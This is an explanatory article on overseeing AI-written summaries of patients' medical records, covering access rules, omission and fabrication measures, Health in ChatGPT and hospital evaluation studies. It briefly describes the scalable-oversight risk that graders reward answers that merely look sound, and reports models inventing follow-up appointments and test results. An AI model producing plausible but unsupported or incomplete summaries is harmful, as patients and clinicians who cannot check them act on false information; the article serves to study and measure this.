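# Oversight of AI Outputs When the End User Cannot Check Them: Patients Reading AI Summaries of Their Own Medical Records

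## Why a patient cannot simply check the summary

Patients in the United States and a growing number of other countries can read their medical records online, and a sizeable minority now ask a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to summarize them in plain language. These summaries are most useful to people who find the original records hard to read, but those people are also the least able to tell whether a summary is right. AI safety researchers call the general problem one of *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let people supervise AI output they could not reliably evaluate unaided.

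### A right to the notes, but not to an explanation

In the United States, two federal rules protect patients' access to their records. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) entitles patients to nearly everything their providers use to make decisions about them. According to HHS, the federal health department, this includes laboratory reports, X-rays, billing records and clinical notes, but not the notes a psychotherapist keeps apart from the main record. A newer rule forbids "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. It has applied since April 2021. It was extended to the full medical and payment record in October 2022, according to *ONC Federal Rule*, a guide from OpenNotes, a movement that promotes sharing notes with patients.

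Delay can count as interference. ASTP/ONC's *Information Blocking 101 Review* (2026), a presentation from the federal office for health information technology, gives the example of a provider that takes several days to release a record it could release the same day. Another example is a software company that refuses to register an app patients use to fetch their records, and such apps are one way for records to reach consumer AI products. Software companies and data networks that break the rule risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while hospitals and doctors can lose part of their Medicare payments. But the right is to the documents as they stand, and HHS notes that a provider answering a HIPAA request need not create explanatory material that does not already exist.

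Other countries give patients different degrees of access to their records. General practices in England must show patients new entries, including free text and hospital letters, but NHS England does not extend the duty to older entries. *Accelerated access to GP-held patient records 2023*, guidance from the BMA, the doctors' union, dates the obligation to 31 October 2023. In Sweden, more than 8 million people had opened their records online at least once by January 2025, according to *Evolving Perspectives on Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records in Sweden* (Moll, Rexhepi and colleagues, 2026). *Open notes in psychotherapy* (2024) reported that health institutions in around 30 countries had begun to offer online access, but Moll and colleagues caution that full access is still far from the norm. A new European Union regulation covering all member states applies from 26 March 2027,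 according to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*. BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025) adds that some obligations start only in 2029 and 2031.

*Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes* (Mannhardt, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues, 2024) notes that clinicians write mainly for themselves, their colleagues, and billing and insurance staff, so the notes in a patient's record contain jargon. It is less clear how much the jargon hinders patients. OpenNotes cites a large study in which more than 90% of patients reported understanding their notes well. Mannhardt and colleagues tested understanding directly by giving 200 volunteers, nearly all of them women over 40, notes to read and four multiple-choice questions per note about what the patient had to do next. With only the original note, the volunteers scored an average of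 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.45 when the note was real rather than composed by a clinician for the study. They were reading about strangers, which must have made the task harder, so the two findings can both be true. Still, patients' reports that they understood a note are weak evidence that they did.

Many people now use chatbots to help them understand their medical information. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in early 2026 that 13% of US adults had uploaded medical information such as test results or doctors' notes to an AI tool. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 20% of US adults surveyed in June reported using chatbots to help understand lab results. The following month, OpenAI began rolling out a health section of ChatGPT to adults across the US, according to Campbell's (2026) *OpenAI once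 again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*.

Producing a summary takes very little machinery. A program sends the text of the record to a language model together with an instruction. The model then writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, predicting each fragment from the instruction, the record and the text it has produced so far. In the tool that Mannhardt and colleagues built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the instruction began "Rewrite this clinical note in simple English" and went on to forbid removing the names of medications and diagnoses. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, wanted something shorter. They asked the same model for a brief summary, without jargon, of the parts that would matter to a non-expert, and showed it a few examples. (GPT-4 is an old model now. The basic procedure has not changed much.)

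The model's predictions also depend on its training data. This lets it explain that hypertension means high blood pressure, but it can also lead the model to include typical blood pressure advice in the summary of a visit where nobody gave that advice. No step compares the finished summary with the record unless the developer adds one.

### Three questions about a summary

Anyone who sets out to check a summary against its *source record*, the notes and other documents from which the model made it, has three separate things to find out:

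1. Does the record support each statement in the summary?
2. Is anything important missing?
3. Is the record itself right?

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source record supports the statements in a summary. A summary can be unfaithful in two ways. A *fabrication*, which many studies call a hallucination, is a statement that nothing in the record supports. A *distortion* has a basis in the record but changes its meaning, for example by giving the wrong dose or leaving out the word "possibly". The line between the two is not sharp. Kambhamettu and colleagues describe a summary that used the words "sore throat and cough" where the doctor had written "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation that often, but not always, causes both. An unsupported statement can also be true, and they found some statements that did not follow from the note but were not necessarily incorrect.

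*Completeness* is the degree to which the summary contains what its reader needs from the record, and an *omission* is missing information that matters to the reader. Completeness is independent of faithfulness. For example, "You saw your doctor in March" is a faithful summary of almost any March visit, but it is useless to the patient because it leaves out what happened at the visit.

Omissions are harder to find than fabrications, largely because they leave nothing on the page to look up. A reader can find a fabrication by checking each sentence in the summary against the record. For omissions, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) write in *OmitEHR*, there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". The reader has to go through the whole record and decide whether each piece of information belonged in the summary. The 5,000 hospital stays they studied had 2.9 million sentences of notes, or about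 580 sentences per stay.

Listing what a summary leaves out is not enough to check it, because summaries are meant to leave things out. Lin and colleagues had a language model compare every sentence of the notes from hospital stays with the account of the stay that a clinician had written for the discharge summary. The clinicians' accounts directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. The remaining 63.5% had no counterpart in the accounts, and presumably most of them did not need one.

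So the checker needs a sense of *salience*: how much a piece of the record deserves a place in the summary. Lin and colleagues turn this into a definition that a computer can apply. Each sentence $s$ of the record gets a salience score, the estimated probability that a clinician would include its content in a summary, given the whole of the record. It also gets a coverage label $f_{\text{cov}}(s, B)$, which is 0 if its content is absent from the AI summary $B$, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly and 2 if the summary states it. The candidate omissions are then

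$$O(B) = \{\, s : s \text{ is among the } K \text{ most salient sentences and } f_{\text{cov}}(s, B) = 0 \,\}$$

where $K$ is the number of sentences someone is prepared to have checked. Coverage is a comparison of two texts, much like a check for faithfulness. Salience is where the medical judgement comes in, and it depends on who is reading. The score in this formula reflects what clinicians put into summaries meant for clinicians. A patient may want other things: one of the people with a history of breast cancer whom Mannhardt and colleagues interviewed looked at the AI material added to her own note and felt that "blood work should be in there".

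Comparing the summary with the record cannot show whether the record itself is right. Mannhardt and colleagues observe that AI versions of a note can only be as accurate as the note. If a doctor typed the wrong year for an operation, a faithful summary will have the wrong year too.

### An invented example

The note and summary below are made up. They do not describe a real patient, and no real system produced the summary.

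The note:

1. 64F, f/u HTN and ER visit 2/11 for L flank pain, now resolved.
2. Ex-smoker, quit 2009. No new complaints.
3. BP 152/88, home readings similar.
4. CT abd/pelvis in ER: no stone. Incidental 7 mm RLL lung nodule, radiology rec CT chest 6 mo.
5. Cr 1.2 (was 0.9), poss 2/2 ibuprofen. Stop NSAIDs, repeat BMP 2 wks.
6. Incr amlodipine 5 → 10 mg daily.
7. RTC 3 mo.

The summary:

> You came in about your high blood pressure and your recent emergency visit for pain in your left side, which has gone away. The scan found no kidney stone. Your blood pressure is still high, so your doctor is raising your amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg a day and talked with you about cutting down on salt. A blood test showed that ibuprofen has affected your kidneys. Stop taking it and similar painkillers, and repeat the blood test in two weeks. You stopped smoking in 2009. Come back in three months.

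Most of this is right. The talk about salt is a fabrication, since the note doesn't mention it. The sentence about ibuprofen is a distortion, because the doctor wrote "poss 2/2", shorthand for "possibly secondary to", and the summary presents this suspicion as a finding. The omission, by far the most serious of the three errors, is the nodule, a small spot in the lower right lung that the scan picked up by accident, together with the radiologist's advice to have a chest scan in six months. The omission is also easy to miss, because a reader who correctly learns that the scan found no kidney stone will probably assume that the scan was clear.

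A patient who has only the summary may notice that she doesn't remember any talk about salt, but she may just as easily decide she forgot it. The ibuprofen sentence gives her no reason for doubt, and she won't suspect anything about the nodule unless someone in the emergency department told her about it. Opening the note is only a limited help. If she searches it for "salt", she finds nothing, but she would also find nothing if the doctor had written "low Na diet". To find the "possibly" that the summary left out, she has to decode "poss 2/2". The word "nodule" is in line 4, but she may not read that far, since she was using the summary to avoid reading the note.

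A clinician who reads the note alongside the summary should catch all three errors in a minute or so, though that estimate is for seven lines, not 580 sentences. Clinicians know that scans turn up incidental findings and that these get lost, so an experienced one checks line 4. A clinician who reads only the summary is not much better off than the patient, because nothing in it is medically odd. The doctor who saw the patient also has the advantage of remembering the visit, but her memory can mislead her. If she talked about salt but never wrote it down, the sentence about it will look fine to her even though the record does not support it.

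A program that checks each sentence of the summary for support in the note would probably flag the salt. Whether it flags the ibuprofen depends on how strictly it treats a missing "possibly". To find the nodule, it has to list what the note contains and the summary lacks. That list also includes the blood pressure reading, the home readings and the absence of new complaints, so the program has to rank the items by salience to put the nodule at the top.

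Suppose the patient never smoked, and line 2 of the note is an error carried over from an old form. The summary matches the note but is wrong about the patient. The program has only the note to check against, so it finds a perfect match, and a clinician has no reason to question the summary. The patient sees the mistake at once. It is worth correcting because smoking history affects how seriously a doctor takes a spot on the lung.

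### The patient and the paid evaluator

Research on scalable oversight has mostly focused on the people AI companies pay to compare and grade their models' answers. Companies train the models on these grades, so an evaluator who cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound will end up rewarding answers for looking sound. This becomes more likely as models produce work that is too specialised or too long for the evaluator to judge. Patients are in a similar position, since the summary exists because they lack the knowledge to judge which details in their record matter and often lack the time to read all of it.

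The long-term worry about AI oversight concerns output that no human could judge. Summaries of medical records are a milder case in one respect, because a physician with enough time can judge them. This makes the case convenient to study, since experts can establish afterwards what a non-expert missed. Laboratory experiments with non-expert judges use the same approach.

Having an expert check the summary is expensive. Kambhamettu and colleagues paid two primary care physicians $60 an hour to validate AI summaries and the links that tied each phrase to the note. A typical summary had 150 words and a typical note 300. Each pair took 10 to 25 minutes to check, or $10 to $25 of labour.

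Those physicians had both texts in front of them and instructions to look for mistakes, and their own health did not depend on the result. The patient in the example typically reads the summary once and acts on it, with no second reader and no answer key. If she doesn't notice that the summary left out the nodule, she misses a chest scan, whereas a paid evaluator's mistake in an AI laboratory usually adds one bad label among thousands, and a second evaluator may outvote it. If the nodule never comes up again, she will not find out about the omission, so she will not learn from it how far to trust the next summary.

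Unlike the evaluator, the patient was at the appointment. When Mannhardt and colleagues interviewed seven patients about their own notes, patients pointed to things that looked wrong to them, including a medication on an AI-written to-do list that the patient no longer took. The sample was small, but larger surveys also find patients reporting mistakes in their records. Patients know what they take, what happened to them and what the doctor discussed with them, but not what a radiologist saw on a scan and nobody mentioned.

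## Health in ChatGPT: record summaries with no clinician in between

Health in ChatGPT, a feature of OpenAI's chatbot, answers patients' questions from their own medical records, and no clinician sees the answers before the patient does. OpenAI announced it on 7 January 2026 as ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT for a small group from a waitlist. One of the sample requests in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) was "Can you summarize my latest bloodwork before my appointment?" More than 70% of the early users' health conversations took place outside the separate space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The version that OpenAI began rolling out to US adults on 23 July can therefore draw on the records in any ChatGPT conversation.

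To connect her records, a user opens the Health tab, searches for her hospital or clinic, signs in to its patient portal and agrees to share. ChatGPT then copies the records, which takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history. Supported sources include hospital systems that use Epic or Oracle Health record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Users can also add health data stored on their phones.

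After that she can ask ChatGPT to explain a visit note in plain language, compare a new test result with earlier ones or summarize what has changed since her last appointment. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, as of late November 2026, selecting a lab result brings up an explanation without her having to ask, and ChatGPT may send "proactive updates" when new records arrive.

Other companies have similar products. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column* names Amazon's Health AI, Microsoft's Copilot for Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare.

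### What the user sees of the record

Users who doubt an answer can browse their synced records in the Health tab. It is less clear how much ChatGPT helps users find the right passage. OpenAI wrote in *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page from the waitlist period, that Health "can cite medical records when applicable". The late November help page doesn't mention citations, or links or dates in the answers, though the feature may still exist. OpenAI does advertise it to hospitals, saying that their version of ChatGPT points back to the supporting information in the chart.

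A user may also not know when ChatGPT is reading her records. In July, it asked for permission each time by default. By late November, the default setting was "Allow low-risk actions", which presumably lets it read them without asking.

Records can be missing because ChatGPT does not support the provider, the user never connected it, the sign-in expired, or the copying did not finish. Records can also be out of date, and OpenAI does warn users about this. It gives the example of a medication that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and tells users to "check important details against the original source". During setup, ChatGPT shows users their conditions and medications so that they can remove old entries and add missing ones. These corrections change only the profile in ChatGPT, not the provider's record.

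This is a sensible use of what patients know, but it helps much less when a document is missing. Suppose the woman in the invented example had her scan at a hospital she never connected, and her own doctor's note didn't mention the nodule. The summary could then cover everything ChatGPT had, accurately and completely, and still leave out the nodule. She can check the sync status of each account in the Health tab, but OpenAI describes no notice within an answer showing which providers' records went into it and how recent they were.

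### The 99.1% figure

OpenAI's most impressive published figure on answers drawn from medical records concerns ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it sells to hospitals, not Health in ChatGPT. *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical use cases involving connected patient records. ChatGPT for Healthcare can now read records from Epic, but individual accounts cannot use that connection. The use cases were clinicians' tasks, such as reviewing a patient's history before a visit, checking medications and preparing a handoff to a colleague.

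OpenAI does not define "safe" in the announcement. A rater could take it to mean that nothing in the response was likely to cause harm, or that no omission could cause harm, which is a far harder standard to meet. OpenAI lists safety and completeness separately among the qualities it evaluates in the consumer product, so the safety figure probably does not measure omissions. OpenAI also does not say in the announcement whether the raters read the patient's whole record, and they could hardly have noticed omissions if they had not.

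Even with a strict definition, the figure would not apply to patients. A doctor preparing for a visit can open the chart, knows what usually goes wrong and is about to meet the patient. A response that is safe for her because she will notice what it leaves out may not be safe for a patient who won't notice.

For the consumer product, OpenAI has published less. It states that physicians "extensively tested" Health in ChatGPT before release, including with connected health data, but gives no results from those tests. It also reports that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a set of challenging health tasks. That is a ranking of models. It gives no rate at which summaries of real patients' records leave out something important. (At the July launch free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so a single rate would not have described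 both groups anyway.)

### What an average can tell one patient

Patients cannot judge the answers, so it is reasonable for the developer to have experts judge a sample in advance. Patients then rely on the result, much as most people rely on the testing of medicines and lifts. With a large sample, a company can tell whether one model is better than another and find common mistakes before release. The results can also help it decide whether a product is good enough to launch.

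About 39 of the 4,363 ratings, or 0.9%, were something other than "safe". If the same rate applied to patients' summaries, which is a generous assumption, a user who received an unsafe summary would see nothing to distinguish it from the others. Someone who asked for 100 summaries over a few years would have about a 60% chance of receiving at least one that was unsafe, if the errors were independent.

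The rate may also be wrong for her. An overall rate is a weighted average,

$$\bar{p} = \sum_{k} w_k \, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the rate of unsafe ratings in use case $k$ and $w_k$ is that use case's share of all the ratings. OpenAI published $\bar{p}$. A patient needs the $p_k$ for records and questions like hers. If the ratings were spread evenly, each of the 27 use cases had about 162. All 39 unsafe ratings could have fallen in a single use case, where the rate would be 24%, and the headline would still be 99.1%. Nothing suggests that the results were that lopsided, but the average can't rule it out. And a patient with a rare disease and records from four hospitals may not resemble anything in the sample.

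A patient's own impression of an AI's answer doesn't replace a clinician's review. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 US adults use either an AI agent for preparing doctor's visits or a plain chatbot in the Google Health app. Clinicians rated the conversations without knowing which system produced them, and many participants gave their own ratings in a survey. Clinicians and participants both preferred the agent on average, but their ratings were not significantly correlated. The researchers conclude that experts and patients notice different aspects of quality. If so, a patient who feels well prepared after a conversation has learned little about how a clinician would rate it.

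### Tests with real records

Few people outside OpenAI have published tests of the product on real connected records. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking the January version to grade his heart health. It gave him an F based on his watch data alone and a D after he connected his medical records. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. His doctor considered him at very low risk of a heart attack. ChatGPT also failed to retain his age, gender and some recent vital signs between conversations, and it sometimes did not use blood tests it had access to. OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the swings and was working to make the responses more stable.

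This was one man's experience with an early version, and asking for a letter grade is more unusual than asking for a summary. His method is still interesting because any patient can use it by asking the same question twice. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't rule out a mistake because both answers may contain it.

MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) includes a contrasting story from the same month. Amy Gleason, an adviser at the federal agency that runs Medicare, says her daughter, who has a rare autoimmune disease, uploaded a huge medical record to ChatGPT after a clinical trial turned her down. ChatGPT answered that she probably did not have the form of colitis that had excluded her. It also found a line in an old tonsil biopsy, "evaluate for autoimmune disease", that Gleason says no one had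 ever seen. This important finding was easy to verify, because anyone can look up a line in a biopsy report once it has been pointed out, but a line that ChatGPT also missed would have stayed unnoticed.

The largest test on real records used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched 2,257 health questions with de-identified records from a pool of 1,945 patients. Gemini answered each question three times: without the record, with a short list of the patient's details, conditions and medications, and with full clinical notes that averaged over 10,000 words. Clinicians graded a subset of 95. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the answers' helpfulness at 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the short list and 0.49 with the full notes. Both the short list and the full notes made the answers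 much more helpful, with no significant difference between the two.

Answers based on the full notes also contained more mistakes about time. An automated grader flagged such mistakes in 5.7% of them, compared with 2.8% of answers based on the short list. For example, Gemini treated discontinued medications as current and called events from years ago "recent". It also omitted relevant information, such as a possible syphilis exposure noted in the record of a patient who asked about the disease's symptoms. Fabrications were rare, but when Gemini was asked about mammogram results and the short list contained none, it made some up. A patient might well notice that an answer lists a medication she no longer takes, but she has no way to recognize invented mammogram results when she asked because she didn't know the real ones.

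Google tested its own model, so the study is no more independent than OpenAI's evaluations, but it does break the errors down by kind. Outsiders face several obstacles to doing the same for consumer products. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test consumer chatbots with simulated users, and report in *Testing the Black Box* that companies restrict automated testing, do not disclose which facts about a user affect the answers, and change their models without version numbers that would let anyone repeat a test. Scoring answers for accuracy also fails to capture omissions. To test connected records, researchers would also need real patients willing to share theirs.

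Tests of triage, the advice on how urgently someone needs care, are more common, but they don't measure whether a summary of a scan report mentions a nodule that the report describes. Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported on a first independent safety analysis, which found that the product did not always recognise emergencies or respond reliably to suicidal thoughts. In July an OpenAI vice president, Ashley Alexander, told reporters that the company's latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time.

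### For and against

Supporters compare the product with what patients would otherwise have, which is usually the raw report when a new result reaches the portal in the evening. Seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, an article on ChatGPT Health and disparities in US health care. Doctors also miss things. In *ChatGPT Health and what AI can do for a broken system*, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, recalls catching a prescription that could have caused her serious complications. The hospital doctor explained that she had about five minutes per patient and that the records did not make such risks clear. Simo is hardly a neutral source, but many patients will be familiar with visits that short.

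Critics reply that a confident wrong answer can be worse than a confusing report, because a confused patient at least knows she needs help. OpenAI advises users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their provider, which is good advice but leaves the checking to people who came to ChatGPT because they couldn't read the record. A Florida man is suing OpenAI over advice that he blames for delayed treatment of a blood clot in his lung. Fierce Healthcare reports that he has asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. Alexander responded that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions and could keep a useful tool from people who have little access to care.

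Users also take on a privacy risk, because HIPAA does not cover records once a patient has moved them into a consumer product. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, no relation to the software company) warned in January that OpenAI could change its terms at any time (*ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). In July OpenAI promised not to train its models on conversations that use connected records, whatever the user's settings. Its *Health Privacy Notice* of 19 November allows training on those conversations, depending on the settings, but still not on the synced records themselves.

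Jordan Dale, who heads medical informatics at Houston Methodist Hospital, is happy for patients to use ChatGPT Health if they show him the chat (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). One of his concerns is that answers go wrong when patients leave out context. A doctor who knows the patient is well placed to notice what is missing, but sees the chat only after the patient has read it, and only if the patient shares it.

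## Counting omissions and fabrications in hospital record summaries

Unlike OpenAI, hospital researchers have published counts of omissions and fabrications, but for summaries that AI wrote for clinicians. Doctors usually check each summary against the notes it was based on, and they mostly report more omissions than fabrications. The published rates differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers count.

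### One hundred emergency visits

The most detailed breakdown of these errors comes from the University of California, San Francisco. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 100 visits by adults whom the emergency department had treated and discharged. For each visit, they gave GPT-4 one doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, and asked it to write a discharge summary using only that note. The summaries were typically 235 words long. The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but its breakdown by kind of error is still useful.

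Two emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) checked each summary independently and then settled their disagreements. They counted omissions, fabrications and "inaccuracies", which are roughly distortions. They decided for themselves which missing information was relevant enough to count as an omission.

Only 33% of the summaries had no errors at all. The residents found at least one omission in 47%, at least one fabrication in 42% and at least one inaccuracy in 10%. They also checked summaries by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, and found omissions in 50%, fabrications in 64% and inaccuracies in 36%. So GPT-4 made far fewer false statements than its predecessor but left something out almost as often. (In its defence, its summaries were more than a third shorter.)

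Omissions were most common in the account of the physical examination, where 20% of GPT-4's summaries left out something relevant, such as a heart murmur or a cut on the patient's left side. Most fabrications were in the plan or among other events of the visit. In 11 cases GPT-4 invented details of follow-up with specialists, including rheumatology and neurology appointments that the note never mentioned. In another seven it invented advice on when to return to the emergency department. Leaving out the murmur probably matters more to the next doctor than to the patient. But patients act on the plan, and someone who reads that neurology will follow up may wait for a call that won't come.

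Patients would catch some of these errors, such as a summary that described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker.

The fabrication rate is somewhat inflated. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the study, and 15 of the 48 fabrications were GPT-4's guesses at how to fill the gaps, which a patient's own record doesn't have. Much of the invented advice about follow-up and when to return was also appropriate for the patient's condition, though the doctor hadn't written it. When Williams and colleagues disregarded both kinds of fabrication, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

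A senior emergency physician then scored how much harm each error could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and three of the 122 errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. Two of the three were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated a "code stroke", the alert that brings a stroke team to the patient, and another left out the measured pressure inside the patient's eye. The third was a fabrication and scored highest, at 6. GPT-4 had again filled a redacted gap, writing that the patient had vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine.

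The low average describes the typical error, but three serious errors in 100 summaries is not negligible for a document that people rely on after leaving hospital. The average also reflects one physician's judgement and depends on how many trivial errors the reviewers chose to record.

### Tools inside hospital record systems

Summarizing a whole record is much harder than summarizing one note. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, has built tools that summarize whole records. A company spokesperson quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) said the tools are used more than 16 million times a month.

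Ten physicians at UC San Diego tried an early version of Epic's tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. They counted 46 comments about missing information and five about fabricated or otherwise wrong information. One summary omitted a patient's ongoing tests for a kidney transplant, which were mentioned in one of the notes it summarized. At least one of the five false statements was a distortion of the record. A physician commented that the summary called a narrowed heart valve "moderate" when the cardiologist had called it "severe".

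These numbers come from physicians' comments rather than a sentence-by-sentence audit, so the physicians may have overlooked errors of both kinds, probably more omissions than fabrications. On the other hand, a physician can call something missing just because she would have liked to read it, which could inflate the count of omissions. Ratings alone would have shown even less. Epic's feedback form required a rating, and 133 of 208 summaries got a positive one, but Kahl and colleagues found criticisms in the comments on some of those too.

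Although the paper is from 2026, the tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) for the notes and summary together. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits like this one, and one physician got a summary of just two notes.

A larger evaluation suggests that the problem of unread notes has persisted. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied Epic's tool for inpatients at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they examined 706 summaries and found that the tool had used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes.

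A limit on input could produce a figure like that. The registry entry for a UCLA trial of Epic's outpatient tool, reproduced on Syfrah, gives a maximum of 24,000 characters or 30 notes, with recent notes chosen automatically. 24,000 characters is about 4,000 words, or five of the emergency notes from San Francisco. If the inpatient tool has a similar limit, it could summarize at most 30 of a patient's 500 notes, or 6%. Hospital notes repeat each other and much of their content doesn't belong in a summary, so the summary wouldn't necessarily omit 94% of what matters. But it would omit any finding that appears only in an excluded note, just as a ChatGPT summary would omit findings from a hospital the patient never connected.

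Bodanki and colleagues measured fabrications with an automated checker, which split each summary into single facts and looked for support for each one. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary. In a validation set of five summaries with 295 facts, the checker agreed with physicians on 96.95%, so it disagreed on nine. If the same error rate held throughout, the true figure would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms and nearer 15% if all nine were missed fabrications. Five summaries are a small sample for either estimate. Yesil Science describes nearly one in eight facts as fabricated, which is a stronger claim than the checker's flags can justify.

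The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair generated for the same patient at different times. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Some of the changes would be legitimate if new notes had arrived between the two summaries, but an error count for one summary may not hold for the next.

The best evidence on a more recent model comes from a Stanford pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. Physicians used the AI text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. TechTarget reports that the physicians flagged omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two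 independent investigators concluded that it posed no risk.

Those physicians were using the summaries in their daily work, so the result is more realistic than a laboratory test but probably less thorough. Fabrications were rarer than in San Francisco, but omissions and inaccuracies were not. A 2026 breast surgery pilot with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports that clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries not thorough enough.

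### From sentences to summaries

Published fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of this kind. The lowest rate is a percentage of sentences, so it is not directly comparable with the San Francisco figure of 42%, which is a percentage of summaries.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments testing prompts for the products of Tortus AI, a company that makes software for writing clinical notes. In each experiment, GPT-4 wrote notes from the transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, not from medical records. Doctors then checked every sentence in the notes and transcripts. They found that 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support, and that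 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%) contained relevant information that the notes left out.

If each sentence has a probability $p$ of containing a fabrication, and errors in different sentences are independent, the probability that a summary of $n$ sentences contains at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The notes had about 29 sentences each. With $p = 0.0147$ and $n = 29$, the formula gives a 35% chance that a note contains at least one fabrication. The chance would be 14% for a summary of ten sentences and 59% for one of 60. The same model can therefore have a fabrication rate of 1.47% or 35%, depending on whether the researchers count sentences or notes.

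Converting the per-sentence rate to a per-summary rate removes most of the apparent gap between the two studies. A 235-word summary has perhaps 14 sentences, so at 1.47% per sentence, about 19% of such summaries would contain a fabrication. Williams and colleagues found 42%, which is a little over twice as many, whereas comparing 42% directly with 1.47% suggests a 29-fold difference. The Mount Sinai summaries had about 60 facts each, and with 11.79% of facts flagged, practically every summary would contain at least one flag.

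The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is not quite true. If a model misinterprets a consultation, it may write several wrong sentences in the same note, and fewer notes are then affected than the formula predicts. In principle, the 191 wrong sentences could be in as few as seven of the 450 notes or as many as 191, so the real share of notes affected is between 1.5% and 42%.

The errors clustered by experiment. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list facts from the transcript before writing the note, it produced 54 fabrications in 25 notes, more than a quarter of all fabrications across the 18 experiments. Treating that experiment separately lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%.

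Omissions are harder to convert because their rate has a different denominator. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, while the 1.47% fabrication rate is a share of note sentences. The transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes, so there were nine times as many omissions as fabrications (1,712 against 191), even though the omission rate was only a little over twice as high. These counts probably overstate the difference, because a fact that a patient took several sentences to convey would count as several omissions if the note left it out.

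### What counts as an error

Researchers also define errors differently. The clinical AI firm Mendel found some fabrication in almost every summary of patients' records written by GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3, according to MDedge. But the firm's researchers also counted statements that were "too general" as fabrications, Clinical Trials Arena reports. By that standard, a summary with "heart disease" in place of the record's "atrial fibrillation" contains a fabrication, though most readers would call it vague.

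To count omissions, someone has to decide what was important enough to include. The two residents who checked each summary in San Francisco initially agreed less often about omissions (91.9%) than about fabrications (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%). Most parts of most summaries presumably had no error, which raises all three percentages because two reviewers who both flag nothing count as agreeing. Emergency and primary care physicians also look for different things. Kahl and colleagues suspect that Epic's use of a single prompt for everyone contributed to the omissions. The physicians who complained of missing information also left 17 comments about irrelevant information.

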